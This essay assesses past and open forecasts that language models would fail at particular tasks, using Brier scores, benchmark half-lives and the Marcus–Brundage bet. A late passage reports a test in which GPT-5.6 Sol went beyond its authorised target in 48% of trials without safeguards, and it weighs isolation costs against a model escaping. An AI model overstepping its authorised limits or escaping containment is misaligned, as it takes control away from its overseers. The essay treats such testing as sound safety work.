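Marcus made a proper forecast in his 2022 reply to Alexander. He accepted that newer models had fixed some of his examples but said that the general problems remained, such as weak reasoning about physical objects, people and practical situations. He offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He added that he would be "very surprised" if GPT-4 turned out to be reliable.

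He was right. Users found mistakes almost immediately, and GPT-4 misidentified the third word of a sentence in the discussion of a test it had passed. If "very surprised" means 95% confidence, his Brier score is 0.0025. But his forecast was easy to get right, because two experienced critics could probably find many errors in a day in any system that answers questions on every subject, and the terms did not say how many errors would be too many.

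The person who ran the GPT-4 test suggested that Marcus try a harder challenge by writing prompts that made GPT-4 look foolish and would mostly do the same to GPT-5. A commenter agreed that if some class of problems stays hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark that models keep failing. Another defended Marcus against the charge of moving the goalposts, arguing that nobody has a complete list of what human intelligence involves, so critics can fairly point to each important ability that is still missing. That is a good defence of saying that models can't do something yet, but not of claiming that a particular ability was out of reach.

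In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker took Marcus's side, doubting that each new GPT, with more parameters and training examples, would avoid the blunders of the one before. GPT-4 avoided all 15 blunders in Alexander's sample. Pinker also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 for legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake one. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had invented. People had started using the technology for serious work before it was reliable enough.

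### More text or a different method

Marcus's broadest claim is about scaling as a method. He apparently wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning". Hallucinations are false statements that a model outputs as fact.

Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on reasoning models, which are language models given extra training in which a program rewards right answers. They write out and check intermediate steps before replying. In a 2025 post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Benjamin Todd argued that these models are much better at the tasks Marcus had listed and are still fundamentally language models. Todd expected scaling to run out eventually but thought it clearly had not yet.

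Both men can be right, because the extra training is more than "pure scaling" and the result is still a language model. Developers changed the method before anyone saw how far training on text alone would take them. The success of reasoning models is therefore a weak test of Marcus's claim, much as the survival of a repaired system is a weak test of a Y2K warning. The mathematics results below do refute the simpler claim that language models can't do difficult reasoning.

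Davis's claim about methods was much easier to score. The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of sentences containing a pronoun that readers can interpret only with common sense. For example, a reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Guessing gives 50%. In *What has surprised me in computer technology* (2022), Davis recalls "loudly assuring everyone" that the challenge was safe until researchers returned to methods based on built-in knowledge. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan emailed him to say that a language model had reached 75%, and by 2022 the best systems were above 90%. Davis admits that he was "way overconfident". If we assume he was 95% confident, his Brier score is 0.9025.

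### Bryan Caplan's exams

Early in 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his midterm exam in labour economics, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studied trends in AI, that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by 30 January 2029. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet*, Barnett picks the AI, it gets one attempt at each of Caplan's six most recent midterms, and Caplan grades its answers as he would a student's.

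Caplan's forecast is one of the best-specified in the field. It states the task, the standard, the grader and the deadline, and using the most recent exams reduces the risk that the AI has seen them. Its main weakness is that Caplan grades the exams himself, although this did not help him.

Three months later a reader gave the same exam to GPT-4. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, and would have come fourth in the class. In Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he first suspected his own blog post had entered the training data, but knowledgeable friends assured him it had not. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had also graded GPT-4's answers and given them the same grade, but was not yet sure the model was good enough to win the bet.

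Caplan then tested GPT-4 on a new exam. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90 on his autumn 2023 midterm, when 50 was enough for an A. Because the exam was new, leaked questions could not explain the result.

Two A's don't formally settle a bet about five exams out of six, but they do show that his reason for making it was poor. He had written that new technologies overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time. Even if that figure is right, it comes from the wrong reference class, since a technology can fall far short of its advertising and still pass an economics exam. Treating the 95% as his probability of winning would give him a Brier score of 0.9025 if he loses, but he never said that this was his probability for the exams.

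### Gold at the mathematics Olympiad

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants how likely an AI was to win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth seven points each. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and biology, and others were superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests.

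The averages usually quoted for this question are 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a model that scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own. The Brier scores are

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

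Both Brier scores are far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The logarithmic scores, 3.77 and 2.45, separate the groups more clearly because the experts gave the result almost four times as much probability as the other group did. The Brier scores also make the individual forecasters look slightly better than they were, because when forecasters disagree, their average forecast always scores better than the average of their separate scores.

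The forecasters could not have known how quickly the method would change. A Google system had come within one point of gold in 2024, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some took it up to three days. The 2025 models worked from the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contest's time limit. A forecaster in 2022 who expected only special-purpose systems to succeed would have been wrong about the method as well as the date.

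Judging the tournament by this question would be unfair, because people remember it for its surprising result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions, including some on renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well across those 38. The question about gold shows that forecasters with a good general record can still be nearly certain, and wrong, about a fast-moving subject.

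### A bet about pictures

Alexander's other dispute with sceptics was about programs that draw pictures from written descriptions. In June 2022 the best-known one, DALL-E 2, could not reliably draw a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A reader named Vitor called him naive, and they bet $100 on whether an AI could draw such scenes by June 2025.

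*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) describes how Alexander and his opponent settled a bet about AI image generation. They had chosen five complicated prompts, and the AI had to draw every element correctly for at least three of them. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, but an independent evaluation found that the pictures weren't good enough. Two newer programs fell short in January 2024, and a version of ChatGPT succeeded around the deadline.

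Vitor's forecast of failure was wrong. Alexander's first guess of a few months was also wrong, by more than two years, and he had counted a success too early. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had a strong claim to winning the bet, but objected to the suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. That objection is fair, since success on three prompts out of five is far too little evidence to show mastery.

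### Grading thousands of claims

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022. The two models graded the claims on the evidence available on 2 March 2026. Among the claims the models could check, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best when he made specific technical criticisms.

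The size of the collection makes it harder to dismiss as cherry-picking, but it doesn't show how well Marcus forecasts, because many of the claims describe the present. If a critic writes in 40 posts that current models still make things up, and in one post that no model will ever pass a certain exam, he can be right 40 times out of 41 and wrong in his only forecast. The collection also averages nearly five claims per post and counts repeated claims many times.

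Another weakness is that Claude and ChatGPT did the grading. Marcus criticises the companies that make them, so any bias towards those companies should have lowered his marks. But the two models were trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people. A better study would separate out the forecasts, merge repeated ones and have people check a random sample of the grades.

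Marcus also published seven predictions for 2024 and later claimed that all seven had come true. A critic he had asked to check them gave him about 3.25 out of 7. Both accepted that nobody had found a robust solution to hallucinations and that companies had started price wars. They disagreed most sharply about the prediction "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". The critic marked it false because the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as the test and that OpenAI had not released it.

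Marcus's prediction that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024 was right as worded. It was also risky, because in January 2024 one prediction market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would appear before 2025. The market's forecast has a Brier score of 0.58, compared with 0.0025 for someone who was 95% sure GPT-5 would not appear. But the critic has the better argument about AI, since a big advance arrived under another name, and anyone who read the prediction as "no big improvement in 2024" was misled.

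The other disputes came from vague terms. Marcus had expected "modest lasting corporate adoption", and the critic pointed to companies everywhere rushing to adopt AI. Marcus answered that a company trying something out has not adopted it. Nobody could judge in early 2025 whether adoption would last, so the prediction should not have been scored yet.

### Ed Zitron and the companies

Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, is a much harsher critic of AI, and many of his claims concern business. Luu reviewed them in 2026. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and a further 30% in the first half of 2026. "Dying" has no clear criterion, but these figures don't fit even a generous reading of the claim.

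Two other forecasts were easier to check. Zitron thought Google's target of 500 million users for Gemini, its AI assistant, was so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive, but Gemini reached 750 million. He also said Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. He had expressed near certainty that Gemini would miss its target, so any sensible scoring rule would penalise him heavily.

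A Reddit user listed Zitron as wrongly predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had actually written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu did not repeat the Reddit user's error, but left the forecast out of the scoring because it was almost bound to come true. The omission is defensible, since easy forecasts can hide bad ones. Ten wrong forecasts made with 99% confidence have an average Brier score of 0.98, where lower is better, but adding 90 safe ones that come true lowers the average to about 0.10.

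Zitron's claims about what the models could do were no more accurate. In 2024 he argued that hallucinations would not become rarer and that this would keep performance at its current level. Luu replied that even then people could get passable code from a model by running its output and letting it try again until the code worked. The model still made mistakes, but the tools caught many of them. In January 2026 Zitron said models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". The Olympiad results of July 2025 contradict this claim, which is about the past rather than a forecast.

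Luu's review is a poor basis for an overall error rate. ChatGPT supplied the list of predictions, Luu was the only grader, and he wrote that the review almost certainly contained several errors. He is also openly contemptuous of Zitron, which can make a grader careless. The individual examples are still reliable because anyone can check the revenue and user figures.

Zitron eventually wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by his prediction. Luu noticed fewer claims with dates after that. A critic who stops giving dates can't be proved wrong by a missed deadline or earn credit for being right.

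### Forecasts that expected too much

People who expected too much of AI have also been wrong. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve forecasts about 2025 made over the previous three years. Nine were forecasts of some striking new ability, and Taylor marked all nine false or mostly false, although one came close. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. That forecast scores 0.36. Someone else expected a model to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark, but the high score Taylor cites was 37.2%.

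Taylor warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. The sample, which was also one of convenience, shows that bold public forecasts for 2025 usually failed, but it is much weaker evidence of what most researchers expected. The tournament participants, who were asked about mathematics whether or not they had a bold prediction to make, expected too little from AI.

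Two of the twelve were forecasts of failure, and they had different results. Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the hard tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor graded this correct and thought AI could perhaps do one of the tasks.

The other was Taylor's own 2023 forecast about a puzzle that asked for exactly 20 words, with certain words repeated two or three times in a row. She expected that a model might solve that puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail something similar that people find easy. The forecast was well designed because it allowed for the published puzzle leaking into training data. It was still wrong, and she attributed her mistake to reasoning models. If "probably" means 70%, the forecast scores 0.49.

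### Ten forecasts for 2026

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) made ten forecasts in January 2026. Five gave AI about an 80% chance of doing a particular task by the end of the year, and five gave it about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. The five about harder tasks are therefore forecasts of failure at about 80% confidence. Its author graded all ten on 13 August, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

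| Area | 80% chance of success | Grade in August | 20% chance of success | Grade in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | Arrange a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Arrange a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
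| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad result was the clearest. Every model had failed the hardest problem in 2025, and in July 2026 several systems got full marks. The score for the harder mathematics forecast depended on its wording. AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. But the forecast was about writing a paper, and several people told the author that the systems could not explain their work well enough. The author thought the systems had beaten the forecast of failure "in spirit".

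Suppose the other four harder tasks remain undone on 31 December. If the mathematics task counts as undone too, the five forecasts of failure average 0.04. If it counts as done, the average is

(4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16

One success in five is what 80% confidence in failure implies, so the author would be well calibrated even on the less favourable reading. Five forecasts are far too few to prove good calibration, and the year isn't over. The author also thinks AI is reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than expected, mostly because of mathematics.

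### Mistakes that models still made in 2026

The forecast of failure that looks safest is that AI agents will fail to plan a wedding, which Planned Obsolescence attributes to their poor reliability and judgement. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself. Current models can do each part of planning a wedding, such as writing to caterers or keeping a seating chart. But an agent has to do hundreds of these tasks over several months, and a single double booking could ruin the day. If it has a 1% chance at each step of making a serious mistake that nobody corrects, it has about a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without one.

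During grading, Fable at first marked the four-minute film as done. When the author asked both models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

Luu had a similar experience when he asked ChatGPT and Claude to check his essay on Zitron. Both found real errors, and he thought the models were halfway decent at a job they had been nearly useless at a year earlier. ChatGPT also reported a number of errors that weren't there, because it took some of his jokes literally. Two people's experiences don't establish an error rate, but they fit Marcus's claim that the models remain unreliable and contradict Zitron's claim that they had stopped improving.

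The table scores the clearest of the settled forecasts, with an assumed 95% where the forecaster gave no number.

| Forecast of failure | Confidence | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models won't beat the Winograd Schema Challenge (Davis, before May 2019) | 95%, assumed | Wrong | 0.9025 |
| No AI gold at the mathematics Olympiad by 2025 (superforecasters, 2022) | 97.7% | Wrong | 0.955 |
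| No AI gold at the mathematics Olympiad by 2025 (experts, 2022) | 91.4% | Wrong | 0.835 |
| GPT-4 will make many reasoning errors in a day's testing (Marcus, 2022) | 95%, assumed | Right | 0.0025 |
| OpenAI won't release GPT-5 in 2024 (Marcus) | 95%, assumed | Right | 0.0025 |
| No system will do more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of 2025 (Marcus) | 95%, assumed | Right | 0.0025 |

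Each forecast that was wrong was about a single test with a clear pass mark, which developers had strong reasons to try to pass. The forecasts that were right were about reliability, a release date, or a varied list of tasks with a deadline less than a year away.

The forecasts about reliability were also easier to get right because they set a high standard for the models. The forecast of "no robust solution to hallucinations" holds whether a model invents one reference in 20 or one in 2,000, though the difference would matter a great deal to a lawyer. A critic would have to state an error rate, the kind of question and a date to make that forecast informative.

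## Weighing a present forecast that a language model will fail

Nobody can score a forecast before its deadline, but people often have to decide before then how far to rely on it. A company may be choosing whether to replace a department, or a security team may be assuming that a model can't break into its network. To weigh a forecast of failure, they have to state it precisely, choose a reference class and use that class to estimate a probability. They then adjust the estimate for the forecaster's record and for how reliable the system has to be, and compare the harm from being wrong in either direction.

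On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks for a bet on AI progress. Marcus wins if AI systems can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027, so his side of the bet is a forecast of failure. In October 2026 the bet had about 15 months to run.

Most other open forecasts of failure are harder to weigh. *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page on the play-money betting site Manifold, includes the claim that "pure" language models will still hallucinate in 2029. A single invented fact could make that true, and people will argue over which models are pure. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI still won't tell novel funny jokes or write clever prose by the end of that year, which depends on the judge's taste. In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a three-year wager about AI's effects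 (*I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*), but effects on society depend on much more than what a model can do.

### What exactly has to fail?

Marcus and Brundage would expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious inventions, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Two tasks need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The last four are at the limit of what people can do, and involve writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

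A restated forecast should give the task, the success rate, the tools allowed and the date. For the proofs, it might read:

*By 31 December 2027, no AI system will be able to translate the proofs in 20 out of 20 test papers into checkable form, using about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.*

Only the proof task has a numerical pass mark. The terms for the other tasks contain words such as "reliably", which a panel of judges will have broad discretion to interpret.

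The terms don't require a language model to work alone. They also let the systems be tailored to a task to some degree, as long as the ten tasks don't need ten completely separate systems. Other forecasters have been stricter. The Pokémon forecast in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, ruled out extra training for the task (fine-tuning) and allowed only general-purpose supporting software.

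The judges are also supposed to decide whether a task is technically feasible, even if no company has attempted it. Brundage could therefore win a task before any AI has demonstrated it, which makes Marcus's forecast slightly riskier than it looks.

The list favours Marcus. Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, and three of them are a prize-worthy book, a prize-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. Even if AI does the other seven, including the briefs and the code, Marcus wins unless it also does one of those three. A scorer should therefore record how many tasks AI did as well as who won.

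The stakes are $20,000 from Brundage against $2,000 from Marcus. At those odds Brundage would break even at a probability of

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 0.91

of eight or more tasks. The odds are weaker evidence of his beliefs than they would be in an ordinary bet, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. The result only decides who picks the charity. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

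### Where the ten tasks stood in autumn 2026

On 2 September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that machines still struggle with many things that smart people can usually do, such as not making things up. Musk had just forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. All ten tasks are digital, so if Musk is right, Brundage wins. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had made Musk a similar offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

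OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra the next day. In the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction. Marcus called the model "pretty impressive" but said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten. He is a party to the bet, and the judges may disagree with him.

The video game task looks closest to done. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Astra scored 62.7% with the test's default software, at a cost of $26,000. With software that let it keep its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 (Willison). Both costs are far below the bet's million-dollar limit. But the bet covers "almost any new video game", and ARC-AGI-3's games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

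Mathematics also progressed rapidly. In early October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of about three hours of heavy computing for each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (*AI #189*). Many of OpenAI's manuscripts came with computer-checked proofs, so AI can clearly translate mathematics into a form that a computer can check at least some of the time. The bet requires it to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers that somebody else has chosen. The judges will also have to decide whether solving a famous problem is "paradigm-shifting", a term meant for Nobel-quality science.

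Progress on prize-worthy books and screenplays is much less evident. A week later, in *AI #190*, Zvi still listed writing among the things that need work.

In early January 2025, when the bet was new, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That was before most of the progress described above, so their forecast is no longer a good guide by itself.

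### A reference class of hard benchmarks

There is no large collection of tasks like these with known outcomes. The nearest substitute is benchmarks that researchers designed to be very hard for the models of the time.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
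| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles with coloured grids | Under 5%, March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Under 6 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | Specialist exam questions | 13.4%, early 2025 | 61.4%, 2026 | More than a year |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra | Between two OpenAI models |

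Some of these comparisons are not exact. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems. The early score is for the original 50 Tier 4 problems, and the later one is for a corrected set of 43. A model can't get full marks on questions with wrong answer keys, so part of the rise could come from the corrections, though nowhere near all of it. Humanity's Last Exam has also had disputed answers, so 100% is an unrealistic ceiling. The OSWorld figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and compare two strong models instead of starting from the benchmark's launch.

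On all four benchmarks with an early low score, the best models passed 50% within about a year and a half. But people may remember these benchmarks partly because their scores rose quickly, so the sample has the same bias as a list of famous mistakes.

Models also probably succeed on benchmarks sooner than at ordinary work. A program can mark a benchmark answer in seconds, so developers can train a model on thousands of similar problems and quickly see whether it has improved. Marking a biography or a business plan takes much more work. Companies advertise their benchmark scores, which gives them another reason to work on whatever the benchmark measures. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to treating success on well-known tasks as evidence of general intelligence.

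Agents score lower on tests that are closer to real jobs. Leading agents completed only about one in four tasks on a University of California, Berkeley benchmark built from the assignments of working professionals, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. One of the benchmark's creators said they wrote it to check predictions that AI would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2026 or 2027. As with other benchmarks, however, developers can now tune their agents to it. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk by a Princeton researcher who evaluates agents, argues that the use of AI at work depends on factors beyond the capability that benchmarks measure.

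### From a half-life to a probability

The simplest way to use the class is to give it a half-life, the time in which half of such tasks fall. If the half-life is h months and the forecast has t months to run, the chance that the task stays undone is

0.5^(t/h)

With a half-life of 18 months and a year to run, this gives 0.5^(12/18) ≈ 0.63.

| Half of such tasks fall within | 12 months to run | 15 months to run |
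|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 18 months | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 36 months | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The choice of class matters far more than three months either way. Nine months suits a test that developers are trying hard to beat, but 36 months may be closer for a task that is hard to mark and has few developers working on it.

The formula assumes that a task no model has yet done is equally likely to be done for the first time in any month, which is doubtful. The tasks that remain after two years are probably the harder ones, so they will take longer than the formula implies, though continued improvement in models works against this delay.

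The ten tasks in the bet, which had been open for 20 months by September 2026, provide a rough check. With a half-life of 18 months, AI should have done about five of them by then, and with 36 months about three. Marcus counts none, and Jessica Taylor thought AI could perhaps do one at the end of 2025. Even a generous count of three would fit the longer half-life better, so 0.75 is a better starting point than 0.56 for a typical task on this list.

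The tasks are not independent, though. One new method can improve many abilities at once, as reasoning models did. Models could therefore solve several tasks on a list in one season, even after 20 months in which they solved none.

### What the forecaster's name adds

A forecaster's record matters if the forecaster can tell which tasks will stay undone. Suppose a critic predicted failure for 90% of the tasks that stayed undone and 60% of the tasks that got done. A new prediction of failure from this critic is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 times as likely if the task will stay undone as it is if the task will get done. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

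To apply it, turn the probability into odds, multiply, and turn the odds back. A probability of 0.56 is odds of 0.56 / 0.44 ≈ 1.27, so the new probability is

(1.27 × 1.5) / (1 + 1.27 × 1.5) ≈ 0.66

With a year to run, the same critic would raise 0.63 to 0.72.

Someone who predicts failure every time has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so their forecast should not change the estimated probability of failure, however often their predictions come true. A skill score shows the same problem across a whole record. A short record also makes the ratio imprecise. If the critic's percentages came from 20 tasks of each kind, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.0 and 2.2, which would put the new probability between 0.56 and 0.74.

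Nobody has published figures from which to calculate a reliable ratio for Marcus. He was right about GPT-4's errors and about the state of these ten tasks at the end of 2025, but he predicts failure so often that his agreement with a forecast of failure is only mild evidence for it. He also helped to choose the tasks, and a sceptic naturally picks ones that look hard. The 36-month half-life already allows for this selection, so counting it again would be a mistake.

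Brundage's opinion is evidence as well. He had spent six years at OpenAI and was confident enough to offer 10:1 odds. Someone who adjusts for Marcus's scepticism should also adjust for Brundage's confidence. Without a good record for either man, it's reasonable to leave the probability unchanged.

### From once to reliably

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difference between doing a task sometimes and doing it dependably. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to estimate the length of task that a model completes half of the time and the length it completes 80% of the time. The 80% length is much shorter.

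In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks 4 hours 49 minutes long with a 50% success rate and tasks 27 minutes long with an 80% success rate. The first length is nearly eleven times the second. For models in METR's first study, earlier that year, the ratio was about five.

If the task lengths that models can complete at 50% and 80% success rates keep doubling at the same pace, the ratio between them gives the delay between a model that does a task 50% of the time and one that does it 80% of the time. Recent estimates put a doubling at about four months, so a ratio of five, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings, means a delay of about nine months. A ratio of eleven means about 14 months.

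A person weighing a forecast can subtract that delay from the time left. Take a task that no system yet does even half the time, with an 18-month half-life for reaching that level. If the forecast has 15 months to run and the judges require 80% success, a system has to reach 50% within the first six months or so. The chance that the forecast of failure holds rises from 0.56 to

0.5^(5.7/18) ≈ 0.80

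With the longer delay it would be about 0.95.

These figures are rough. METR's range for the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time ran from under two hours to more than twenty, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. An 80% success rate can also mean either that a model fails one attempt in five on every task, or that it always completes four tasks in five and never completes the other. Retrying helps only in the first case.

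Some of the bet's tasks require more than 80%. On the proofs, a system that gets each paper right with probability p has a p²⁰ chance of getting all 20 right.

| Chance of success on each paper | Chance of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A system could therefore be very useful to mathematicians and still fail the test. However, a computer checks each formal proof, so the system can keep trying until one passes. This check has no equivalent for obituaries. It can't detect whether the system has translated the wrong theorem, but it catches most other errors.

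### Putting the bet together

The individual tasks have to be combined before they say much about who will win. Start with assumptions that favour Brundage. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of managing each of the seven more ordinary tasks, independently. Suppose also that it has a 30% chance of managing at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, a 5% chance of at least two, and a 1% chance of all three. Brundage can win with seven ordinary tasks and one of the others, with six and two, or with five and three:

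0.478 × 0.30 + 0.372 × 0.05 + 0.124 × 0.01 ≈ 0.16

With less generous assumptions (75% for each ordinary task, and 15%, 2% and 0.3% for the others), his chance is about 3%. So the forecast of failure has a probability between 84% and 97%, and 90% is a fair single estimate.

Most of that confidence comes from the three hardest tasks, so it doesn't imply a 90% chance that AI will fail to write a clean legal brief. The estimate depends most on how the judges interpret "Nobel-caliber". If they decided that OpenAI's mathematical results already qualified, Brundage's chance under the generous assumptions would rise to about 50%.

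### What each mistake costs

A 90% forecast may be far too weak for a safety plan, even if it is good enough for a friendly bet. As with Y2K repairs, a precaution makes sense when it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose isolating a model during tests costs a company $2 million, and an escape would cost $100 million. Isolation is worth paying for if the chance of an escape is above 2%. A 90% forecast that the model can't escape leaves a 10% chance that it can, which is five times the threshold.

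OpenAI faced a decision of this kind with Astra. It had set a "critical" threshold for cyber capability, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company slowed the release to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach the threshold. It later concluded that Astra had reached it. Waiting for proof before adding the tests would have been the better choice only if Astra had stayed below the threshold.

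Trusting a model too much is expensive too. A law firm that dismisses its researchers because a model has written one good brief may have to pay for invented cases in the next. A forecast that the model will fail one time in ten gives the firm a reason to keep people checking the model's work.

The two users should therefore test the same model differently. A safety team needs to know the most the model can do, given the most helpful software and plenty of attempts, while an employer needs to know how it performs in ordinary use. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points solely because of the surrounding software, and a safety team that planned around the lower score would have badly underestimated the model.

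A test with no failures also leaves some risk. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0% (OpenAI). Zero failures in 100 independent trials would still be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 3%. At that rate, a model that did 1,000 such tasks a day would fail about 30 times a day.

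### Are old inventions the wrong comparison?

One objection to applying the historical record here is that aeroplanes and rockets have little in common with language models. The Wrights needed months to build a new machine, and a crash could kill the pilot. A developer can test thousands of versions of a program in a week and send the best one to millions of people. Forecasts of software failure could therefore become outdated much sooner than those about flight.

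This is right about speed, which is why the half-lives above come from AI benchmarks. Older cases are still useful for finding mistakes in reasoning. Newcomb treated the need for a new design as a law of nature, and a critic of language models can make the same mistake.

The objection would also be decisive against the benchmark figures if forecasts about language models followed a clearly different pattern. Suppose people recorded 50 open tasks in advance and checked them a year later. About 31 would remain undone if the half-life were 18 months, and about 20 if it were nine months. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large if the tasks were reasonably independent. Ten tasks would be too few to distinguish the two half-lives with much confidence.

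### Progress that stops

Marcus made a different complaint in a talk that R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes. He said that scaling laws, the observed patterns in how a model's performance changes with its size and training, are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law" and could stop holding.

Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, compares this to the space programme. NASA's share of the American budget rose roughly fortyfold in seven years, and the agency put people on the Moon eleven years after its founding. Someone in the 1960s could easily have expected bases on Mars to follow, but the share then fell by half, and progress in human spaceflight slowed with it. Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, thought spending on language models might run into the same trouble.

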